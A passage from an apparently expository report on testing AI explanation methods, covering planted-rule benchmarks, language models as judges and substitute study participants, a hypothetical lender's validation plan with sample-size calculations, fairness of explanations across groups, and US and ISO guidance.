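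$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

Here x is the picture, S_j is the part and f is the model's score. Ordinary background fills the space where the part was removed, so the picture has no hole. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the model was trained on.

The researchers extended this design to three kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then traced each outline as a series of distances from the bird's centre to get data that resemble a signal over time. For tabular data, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A case belongs to the positive class if

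$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

They trained a neural network on these cases and defined each feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step.

They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. Their main measure, similarity, adds up the smaller of the true and estimated shares of importance for each component, so a perfect match scores 1. If the true shares are 70%, 30% and 0%, and a method gives 40%, 30% and 30%, the similarity is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7.

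| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| LORE (rules fitted near one case) | – | – | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT (compares the network's activity with a reference input) | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values by sampling) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
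| T-SHAP (Shapley values for stretches of time, two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. KernelSHAP probably failed on time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature.

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is unsurprising, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which is almost how the researchers defined true importance. SHAP and integrated gradients instead compared each case with an input of all zeros. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, applying the formula directly shows that these two comparisons rank the features differently. Lowering each feature by one step reduces the sum by 0.00006 for x₁ and 0.0028 for x₂, so x₂ matters far more. Setting each feature to zero reduces the sum by 0.5 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. The benchmark counts the second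 ranking as wrong, although both are correct.

A lender that used this table to choose its tool would probably choose badly, because an adverse action notice compares the applicant with someone the lender would approve, which is much closer to the second calculation. The planted answer has to use the same comparison as the explanation it checks.

Even when the right explanation is known, the ranking of methods depends on how the tester scores a match. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity to the known explanation but came first on a second measure, which is higher when a map ranks important areas above randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.93 on this measure, while the gradient scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separated the bird from the background but did not divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts.

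### Whether success carries over to a real model

The main objection to these tests is that a tool may succeed on a planted rule and fail on a real model. The tabular test had three features and a smooth formula, while the credit models in the FinRegLab study had up to 652 features, many of them correlated. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept that artificial data may miss the complexity of real applications and recommend using their benchmark alongside other evaluations.

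Failing a test on a simple model is stronger evidence about how an explanation tool will do on a harder model than passing is. If a tool names income when the model plainly ignores income, and the test used the right comparison, the result gives no reason to trust the tool on a harder model. A tool that passes still needs a harder test. The same is true of the randomisation test for heat maps.

A tester can also make the planted case more realistic. A lender, for example, could keep its real applicants' records, which preserves their correlations, and replace only the outcomes with ones generated by a known rule. It could then add features that affect the outcome only in combination, or let two features carry nearly the same information, and see when the tool starts to fail. If the tool fails as soon as two features interact, and the lender's real model contains many interactions, an earlier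 perfect score is weak evidence that the tool will explain that model correctly.

Testing with planted rules still doesn't show whether the explanation for a particular refusal is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish metrics that assess explanations where they are used from metrics that need a specially built setting and are better suited to comparing methods. A lender needs both kinds. It can use planted rules to choose a tool and a metric, then apply that metric to its own model and compare the result with the result for random features.

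### Evaluation Cards

Specialists often know of weaknesses in a metric that are missing from the paper where a validator finds it. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found that researchers use the same name for different metrics, leave out the conditions under which results are valid and rarely discuss disagreements between metrics. They propose that anyone who introduces a metric fill in a card with 12 fields in four sections. The table summarises the card and their example, the deletion score.

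| Section | What the author declares | Entry for the deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The metric's name, the property it measures and whether people take part | Faithfulness, measured by software alone |
| Scope and context | The models and data it suits, and its assumptions | Attributions for images and text; assumes the replacement value is meaningful |
| Implementation and validation | Available code, supporting evidence, ways to game the metric and known failures | A method can game it by naming features whose removal makes the input look unnatural; correlated features can mislead it |
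| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, which to prefer if they disagree and when not to use this one | Preferable to insertion for finding features the model needs; unsuitable for use on its own |

The field on gaming is for stating how a method could get a good score without being any better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ways to raise scores on metrics that remove words from a text. Some newer methods openly aim for a high score. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the ranking of features that does best on insertion and deletion. This may produce good explanations, but the same scores are no longer an independent check on them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion score, but then examines the network's internal computation to see how it produced that score.

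The card needs a field for whether a high or a low score is good. In the example, a good explanation makes the model's confidence fall quickly, which gives a small area under the deletion curve, so a low score is good. Yet the card describes a high score as the one a cheating method would achieve. The evidence field covers sensitivity, stability and correlation with related metrics, but several metrics could agree because they share a fault. A lender that fills in a card for its own metric should also include how the metric performed on a planted rule.

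### Language models as judges of explanations

Planted rules can check whether an explanation is faithful, but testing whether it is understandable requires people. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models.

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step). The model took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. The researchers then recruited 48 people online to rate six explanations from one task, predicting whether a telephone customer would leave.

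The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, which people and GPT-5.4 rated on eight qualities. Across the resulting 32 pairs of average ratings, the Spearman correlation was 0.69. The separate correlations varied widely.

| Quality | Correlation between people and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 |
| Interpretability | 0.63 |
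| Clarity | 0.39 |
| Actionability | −0.89 |

Each of these figures comes from only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. The actionability result therefore suggests that the judge may reverse people's preferences, but it doesn't show that the judge usually does so.

The overall figure of 0.69 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Suppose people generally give high marks for clarity and low ones for transparency. A judge that followed the same pattern could give all four explanations identical marks on each quality and still correlate well with people across the 32 pairs, but its marks would be useless for choosing an explanation.

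The judge's ratings of faithfulness are the least useful. For SHAP and LIME, they had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a score computed by removing features in order of importance and measuring the change in output. That score may be distorted, so the mismatch alone does not show which measure is wrong. But the prompt to the judge, GPT-5.4, named the method behind each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. The ratings may therefore reflect SHAP's reputation. A tester could check this by hiding the method's name and mixing in explanations with shuffled features. If the shuffled explanations get the same ratings as the real ones, the judge cannot detect unfaithfulness.

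### Language models as substitute participants

A tester can have a language model do the task a person would do, rather than only asking for opinions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published human studies and ran them on 14 models that can read both text and images. In the loan study, it checked whether each model, like people, was less willing to make bigger changes. In the other four, it checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

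| Task | Result with people | Average correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Say how likely you are to see a recommended film | Ratings of six kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learn a rule from examples, then apply it | Counterfactuals best, then causal explanations, then none | 0.71 |
| Guess whether someone earns over $50,000, with AI advice | Similar past cases best, then no AI, then highlighted features | 0.67 |
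| Improve a medical model by editing its training data | A combined display best, then data alone, then model behaviour alone | 0.57 |
| Say how willing you are to make changes after a loan refusal | Less willing when the changes were bigger | 0.51 |

The average across the five tasks was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst at 0.31.

Three of the five tasks compared only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with the correct order, so a positive correlation for one model is weak evidence. The models were also trained on largely similar text, so agreement among 14 of them is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

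Kenny and colleagues explain when a model can get the order right despite getting the scores wrong. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ the model's errors in reproducing them. The order is safe if

$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 60 with one explanation and 50 with another. A model that scores 20 points too high on the first and 15 too high on the second gets 80 and 65, which preserves the order. If it scores 5 and 20 points too high instead, it gets 65 and 70, which reverses the order. A model is therefore most reliable as a substitute for people when explanations differ greatly in their effect, and least reliable for choosing between two similar letters.

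The substitute models guessed people's professions from short biographies so well unaided that explanations had little room to help, and the researchers left this task out of the main analysis. In the task of improving a medical model, some models misread the information or used feedback poorly, and two Claude models tended to reverse the human ranking. In the income task, the comparison with no AI combined the effects of the advice and the explanation, so it did not isolate the explanation's effect.

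Collecting more responses from a model does not fix these failures. With 100 responses, the models' rankings matched those from the full data in 93% of pairwise comparisons, but this figure compares the models' rankings with their own, not with people's. Repeated answers from one model also do not reproduce the range of knowledge and attention among real applicants. Both teams recommend using language models to supplement studies with people, for example by narrowing down a long list of candidate explanations.

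An organisation that uses a language model in place of human participants should first try it on an experiment whose human results are known. In the FCA study, people who saw the exact rule behind a credit refusal were less likely to notice that the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. If the model reports this mistake whichever explanation it is given, it cannot show which explanation would help applicants find it. The tester should change the names and figures first, because the published study may be in the model's training data.

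## A complete test plan for a lender, and what changes for a hospital or an employer

A lender that sends reasons to refused applicants needs most of the tests from the earlier cases. It should run the easier tests first and the more demanding ones only on explanations that pass. Suppose an American bank receives 100,000 credit card applications a year and refuses 40,000. Its model uses boosted decision trees, as XGBoost does, and 120 features, which the bank has grouped into 12 factors that applicants would recognise. For each refusal, software uses baseline Shapley to calculate how much each factor contributes to the gap in risk between the applicant and a reference applicant who only just qualified. A language model then writes the letter from the four factors that add most to the applicant's risk. The bank and all its numbers, including the pass thresholds, are made up for illustration.

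### The plan

The bank starts by writing down who will use the explanations and for what. Refused applicants need to know which factors the refusal depended on and be able to spot mistakes in their records. The bank doesn't promise in its refusal letter that changing those factors will get them approved, so the plan doesn't test for that. The bank's validators will also tally the reasons across thousands of refusals to look for patterns.

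| | Claim | Test | Comparator | Pass threshold | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Live system** | The reasons come from the model and data behind the decision | Recompute the scores and reasons for 300 refusals from a trial run | The live system's records | No mismatches | Fix the fault and draw 300 new cases |
| **Known answers** | The tool finds the right reasons when the tester knows them | Keep real applicants' records, set the outcomes by a rule with three factors, train a model and explain 1,000 refusals | Three random factors | All three factors correct in 95% of cases | Change the tool or its settings |
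| **Faithfulness** | The refusal depended on the reasons in the letter | Give 1,000 refused applicants the reference applicant's values for the named factors and measure the fall in risk | Four random factors, and the best possible four | On average, 80% of the fall from the best four; a bigger fall than random factors in 95% of cases | Send no letters until a repaired version passes on new cases |
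| **Stability** | The reasons do not depend on the training seed | Retrain the model 20 times on the same data and compare the reasons for people whom every version refuses | Two runs of one version, which must agree exactly | An average overlap of three reasons out of four for 90% of applicants | Merge related factors or average several models |
| **Wording** | The letter gives the computed reasons and no others | Two staff members separately list the reasons, values and directions in 300 letters | The computed list, which they have not seen | No errors of substance | Use fixed phrases instead of a language model |
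| **Users** | People judge refusals as well with the new letter as with the old one | Show right and wrong refusals to 1,090 people per letter | The old letter | The 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of 5 points | Revise the letter and test it on new people |
| **Groups** | No group gets worse explanations | Repeat the calculations above for each group | The average for all applicants | No group more than 5 points below average | Find and repair the cause before launch |

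If a test near the top of the table fails, the results below it are worthless. If the explanation software still uses last year's model, or fills in missing values differently from the live system, a high faithfulness score doesn't apply to the system making the decisions. The live-system test would probably have caught the mismatch between score and refusal in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case.

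The known-answers test is hard to pass by luck because there are 220 ways to choose three factors from 12. The rule has to use the same reference applicant as the letters, and the test should include only people who are worse than the reference on all three factors. The tester also has to confirm that the trained model follows the rule and hasn't learned a substitute for one of the three factors.

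The faithfulness test needs little extra computation. With 12 factors, baseline Shapley already scores all 2¹² = 4,096 hybrids of the refused applicant and the reference applicant. These include all 495 ways of replacing four factors, so the tester can look up which four lower the risk most. Suppose replacing the four factors named in the letter lowers an applicant's log-odds of default by 1.6, replacing the best four lowers them by 1.8, and replacing an average set of four lowers them by 0.6. The named factors then achieve 89% of the largest possible reduction. A low percentage would suggest that two factors affect the refusal only in combination, because Shapley shares can rank such factors too low.

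The bank could name the best four factors every time, but it would then pass this test automatically and need a different one, such as a sufficiency test.

### How many cases and people

The user test compares two proportions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct judgements from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, each letter needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25\,]}{(0.80-0.75)^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

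people, if each of them makes one judgement. A fall from 80% to 70% would need only about 290. The FCA planned for 2,215 people per explanation, probably because it compared four explanations and could not count on a starting rate as high as 80%. Starting from 50% raises the figure to about 1,560, and correcting for three comparisons with the same baseline raises it to about 2,080.

The letter passes only if the confidence interval excludes a five-point fall. Finding no difference isn't enough, because with 100 people per letter the bank would miss a real fall of that size about 87% of the time. If the two letters are equally good, a study with 1,090 people per letter has an 83% chance of meeting this standard.

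The live-system and wording tests look for rare failures, so they need a different calculation. If a share p of all letters is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a sample with no errors is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, or 400 wrong letters a year at this bank. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters with no errors. If 0.3% of letters were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 41% of the time.

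### Why no published threshold is universal

The same score can be good on one model and poor on another. In the FinRegLab study, improving the four features that the signed SHAP tools named turned only 13% of the complex models' refusals into approvals. A bank that required 70% of refusals to become approvals would have rejected tools that had found features the models used.

Different measures also test different claims, so a threshold for one can't be used to judge a score on another. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen measure and the reasons for choosing it, which lets outsiders dispute both. Thresholds should also be published with the reasons for choosing them.

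A bank can justify a threshold by working out what a useless explanation would score, what a good one could score, and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose random sets of four factors achieve 35% of the best possible fall in risk, and the tool achieves 90% on the model with the planted rule, where the bank can confirm that it names the right factors. A threshold of 80% is then far above chance, and a working tool can reach it.

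Cost matters most for the wording test. If the bank decides that 400 letters a year with a false reason would be too many but that it could find and correct 40, it needs to limit the error rate to 0.1%, which requires checking 3,000 letters instead of 300. The 300-letter test in the table is defensible only if the bank also has software that compares every letter with the computed reasons.

The bank also has to say whether a threshold applies to the result in the sample or to the tool's true rate. A tool that finds all three planted factors in 950 of 1,000 cases has scored 95%, but its true rate could be as low as 93.5%. The bank should settle both this and the threshold before it sees any results.

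### Checking the letter against the computed reasons

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested letters that language models wrote from SHAP values. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four public datasets, one on credit, one on employment and two on education. Five language models received each person's data and the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values, and wrote a letter explaining the decision. Another language model then listed the values, directions and order stated in each letter, without seeing the correct ones. The researchers checked 100 of these lists by hand and found 94 fully correct.

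| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the letter presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. The two small models did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the German credit data, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way. It also changed facts to fit the explanation, writing that employees with outside job offers had received few.

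The invented bank avoids much of this risk because it gives the language model only adverse factors, so the model has no favourable ones to misreport. Other errors are still possible. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned, on average, about one feature beyond the top three in each German credit letter. The prompt allowed this, but someone reading a refusal letter would think the extra feature was a reason for the refusal. The bank's two readers therefore have to check for added features as well as mistakes.

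A bank can remove the problem by writing one fixed phrase for each of its 12 factors. Staff check the 12 phrases once, and software checks that each letter contains the right ones. A language model's letter may be easier to read, but the bank should keep it only if the user test shows that people do better with it.

### Explanations can be worse for some groups

An explanation tool that works well on average can still work badly for one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the simple model inside an explanation reached the same decision as the real model. When LIME explained a neural network trained on law school data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. On an income dataset, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points. When the model was a logistic regression, the same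 gaps were only 2.0 and 2.4 points.

SHAP had no gap when the explanation included every feature, because its shares add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features. A refusal letter lists at most a handful, so a lender can't rely on the result for full explanations. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which also compared groups on stability and other properties, lists SHAP among the methods more likely to show disparities, and found that disparities were more likely when the model was complex.

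Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was not always the minority, so the bank has to include every group in the comparison, not only those it expects to be disadvantaged. They also found that retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Gaps of one or two points remained, so the bank has to test a repaired tool again.

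Putting the reasons into words can add a further gap between groups. In the employment data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience (53% against 26%). As a result, only 37% of women received a letter that gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men.

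Hiding people's sex or age from the language model would not have fixed this, because the error depended on their experience. When the researchers labelled young employees as older ones and changed nothing else, accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. Other differences did come from the label. On the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that race or gender had played no part in 38% of its letters to non-white applicants, but in only 12% of those to white applicants. The letters had a limit of 250 words, and those with a disclaimer explained less of the applicant's record.

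To separate these causes, Van den Bulck and colleagues wrote each letter three times, with the protected attribute shown, hidden and swapped. A bank can do the same. The two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups when the attribute was hidden, so using one of them with the attribute hidden is a sensible starting point. However, 100 people per dataset are too few to rule out small gaps.

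Stability needs a separate comparison across groups, because reasons could stay steady for most applicants but change at every retraining for one group. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes a measure of such differences. The invented bank can get a similar result from its own plan by reporting the overlap in reasons between model versions separately for each group.

Each group needs a sample large enough to judge a five-point limit. With 100 cases and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is too wide. With 400 cases it is about three. Comparing groups in the user test requires a much larger sample. Detecting whether a new letter harms one group by five points more than another would take about 2,100 people in each of four cells (two letters, two groups), or about 8,400 in all. Most lenders will be able to rule out only larger differences. An American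 lender also generally can't ask card applicants for their race or sex, so it would have to estimate group membership or recruit participants who volunteer the information.

### Who should run the tests

Some choices in the plan have several defensible answers, and whoever makes them can pick a convenient one. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same person and boosted-tree model, and got clearly different answers about which features mattered. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. In a small constructed example, changing the comparison group moved almost all the attribution for a decision from one feature to another.

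Bordt and colleagues call lending an adversarial setting because the bank and the refused applicant want different things. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. It can get one by trying several reasonable explanation methods and choosing the one that suits it, without lying or tampering with the software.

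Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. The hiring experiments show that this is good advice for detecting discrimination. But the law also requires the reasons in a credit notice to be accurate, so someone has to test the reasons too. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can check whether explanations are consistent with the model, and most of the plan consists of such checks. They also point out that no single explanation is uniquely correct, which is a reason to choose the explanation method and the reference applicant in advance.

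The hypothetical bank should therefore have people who did not build the model and gain nothing from its launch choose the cases, comparators and thresholds. These testers should also recompute the reasons with a second reasonable reference applicant and check which letters change. Suppose 300 of 1,000 letters change, and in 200 of those the reason is length of credit history with the bank's reference applicant but missed payments with the alternative. The bank has then picked the reference applicant that more often produces the reason applicants are least able to dispute. That may be a coincidence, but the bank should have to explain its choice.

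### What the US guidance and the technical standards add

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design and assumptions, outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what happened, and ongoing monitoring looks for changes after launch. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank needs to use a model sooner, it should give more attention to the model's limits and consider restricting its use.

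The regulators mention interpretability once in the guidance. They write that for some models, using "interpretability measures" or comparing the model with others may be more practical than assessing the theory behind it. They treat explanations as evidence about the model and include no test of whether the explanations are accurate. They also define model risk by its adverse financial consequences. A letter with the wrong reason harms the applicant but may cost the bank nothing, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and never check its letters.

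SR 26-2 is more useful on independence. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get the model changed. The regulators add that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure, so an internal team can qualify. A bank that buys its model or explanation tool from a vendor still has to validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

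The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law, which would include inaccurate credit notices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers the invented bank's boosted trees but excludes generative and agentic AI, so the bank has to rely on its own controls for the language model that writes its letters. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

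In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) say that a system should give reasons, its users should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and the system should operate only where it was designed to and is confident enough. They separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, and note that only decision accuracy had established measures.

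The last principle, knowledge limits, adds a row to the plan. An applicant whose record is unlike anything in the training data may still get a score and four clear reasons, all of them unreliable. The bank could mix 200 invented records of this kind with ordinary ones and require the system to refer at least 95% of the invented records, but no more than 2% of the ordinary ones, to a member of staff.

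In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, that catalogues methods and considerations by audience and by stage in a system's life. It separates evaluating the explanation tool from using explanations to evaluate the model, which SR 26-2 does not do. It also has stages for continuous validation and re-evaluation after launch. An ISO/IEC draft from March 2025 had an annex on how explanations can mislead, including through confirmation bias and excessive persuasion. These risks are a reason to measure what people do with a letter instead of asking whether they like it.

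### When to test again

SR 26-2 ties the frequency of validation to how often and how much a model changes, and sets no fixed interval. The hypothetical bank lists in advance the events that trigger revalidation and the tests it will run after each one.

| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model or new cut-off | Live system, faithfulness, stability, groups |
| New explanation software, settings or reference applicant | Live system, known answers, faithfulness, stability, groups |
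| New language model, prompt or letter template | Wording and groups; users if the letters read differently |
| New data source or a marked change in who applies | Live system, faithfulness, wording, groups |
| Two confirmed complaints about false reasons in a month | Live system and wording, on that month's letters |
| A year with none of these | Live system and wording, on 300 new cases each |

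The user test is the most expensive, and the plan includes it only once because retraining the credit model doesn't change how people read a letter. The language model needs closer monitoring than its role in the system suggests, because a supplier may update it without the bank changing anything. The bank should therefore record the language model's version with every letter. It should also keep an old version of the credit model to detect the kind of gradual drift that Caraker and colleagues simulated.

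### What changes for a hospital or an employer

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) matches the desirable properties of an explanation to the uses of AI that European law treats as high-risk. It calls for faithfulness in all of them. For safety-critical uses, which in the paper include medical diagnosis, it adds robustness to small changes and a form that experts can check against their own knowledge. For loans and jobs, it adds expert checking and advice that the applicant can act on. Expert checking is a test of plausibility, so it is useful only after the explanation has passed a faithfulness test.

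| | Hospital with a chest X-ray model | Employer with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Known answers** | Plant a marker in the training images and see whether the heat maps find it | Add a rule to the prompt that decides some cases and see whether the stated reasons cite it |
| **Faithfulness** | Cover the highlighted area, and random areas of the same size | Change one detail of a résumé, and swap names that suggest the same race and sex |
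| **Stability** | Make trivial changes to the image; retrain the model | Run each résumé several times |
| **Wording** | Check any written report against the image findings | Score the reasons that people receive, not the model's working draft |
| **Users** | Compare doctors with no AI, with AI alone and with AI plus explanation, on cases that include wrong advice | See whether recruiters overrule wrong recommendations |
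| **Groups** | Compare patients by age, sex and ethnicity, and also by scanner | Compare the detail and tone of reasons given to equally qualified people |
| **Action on failure** | Remove the heat maps; remove the AI if doctors do worse with it than without it | Stop using the stated reasons; stop using the model if a protected attribute changes its decisions |

For a hospital, the user test is the hardest part of the plan because it needs hundreds of decisions where the doctor is right and the model is wrong. Bordt and colleagues regard medicine as largely cooperative, since the company and the doctors both want a correct diagnosis. That removes the motive to pick an explanation that is hard to contest, but a vendor still wants to make a sale, so the hospital should run its own tests.

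Group comparisons may matter even more in medicine. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, warns of "double jeopardy", in which the patients most exposed to a discriminatory prediction may also get the least reliable explanation of it, making it harder for the doctor to notice the problem.

For the employer, the hardest part is collecting enough decisions that reverse when an attribute is changed. In the earlier illustration, changing the applicant's race reversed about 50 decisions on 1,000 résumés. Even if the stated reasons had mentioned race in all 50, the true rate of omission could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 reversed decisions, and so about 6,000 résumés. The employer should run this test first, because a model that changes its decisions with the applicant's race has failed, even if its explanations are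 accurate.

The employer's group row also covers differences in how explanations are worded for different groups, which a bank with fixed phrases can ignore. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified candidates, both rejected, one with a White man's name and one with a Black woman's. He is told that the employer would reconsider once he has closed a particular gap, while she is told only that she does not appear to meet the requirements. An audit of decisions alone would miss this difference because both candidates were rejected.

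In all three organisations, the explanation tested has to come from the system in use, someone independent has to set the thresholds before seeing the results, and the test has to include a comparator that a useless explanation would fail to beat. Without that comparator, LIME's reasons for credit decisions and the hiring models' stated reasons would both have looked adequate.
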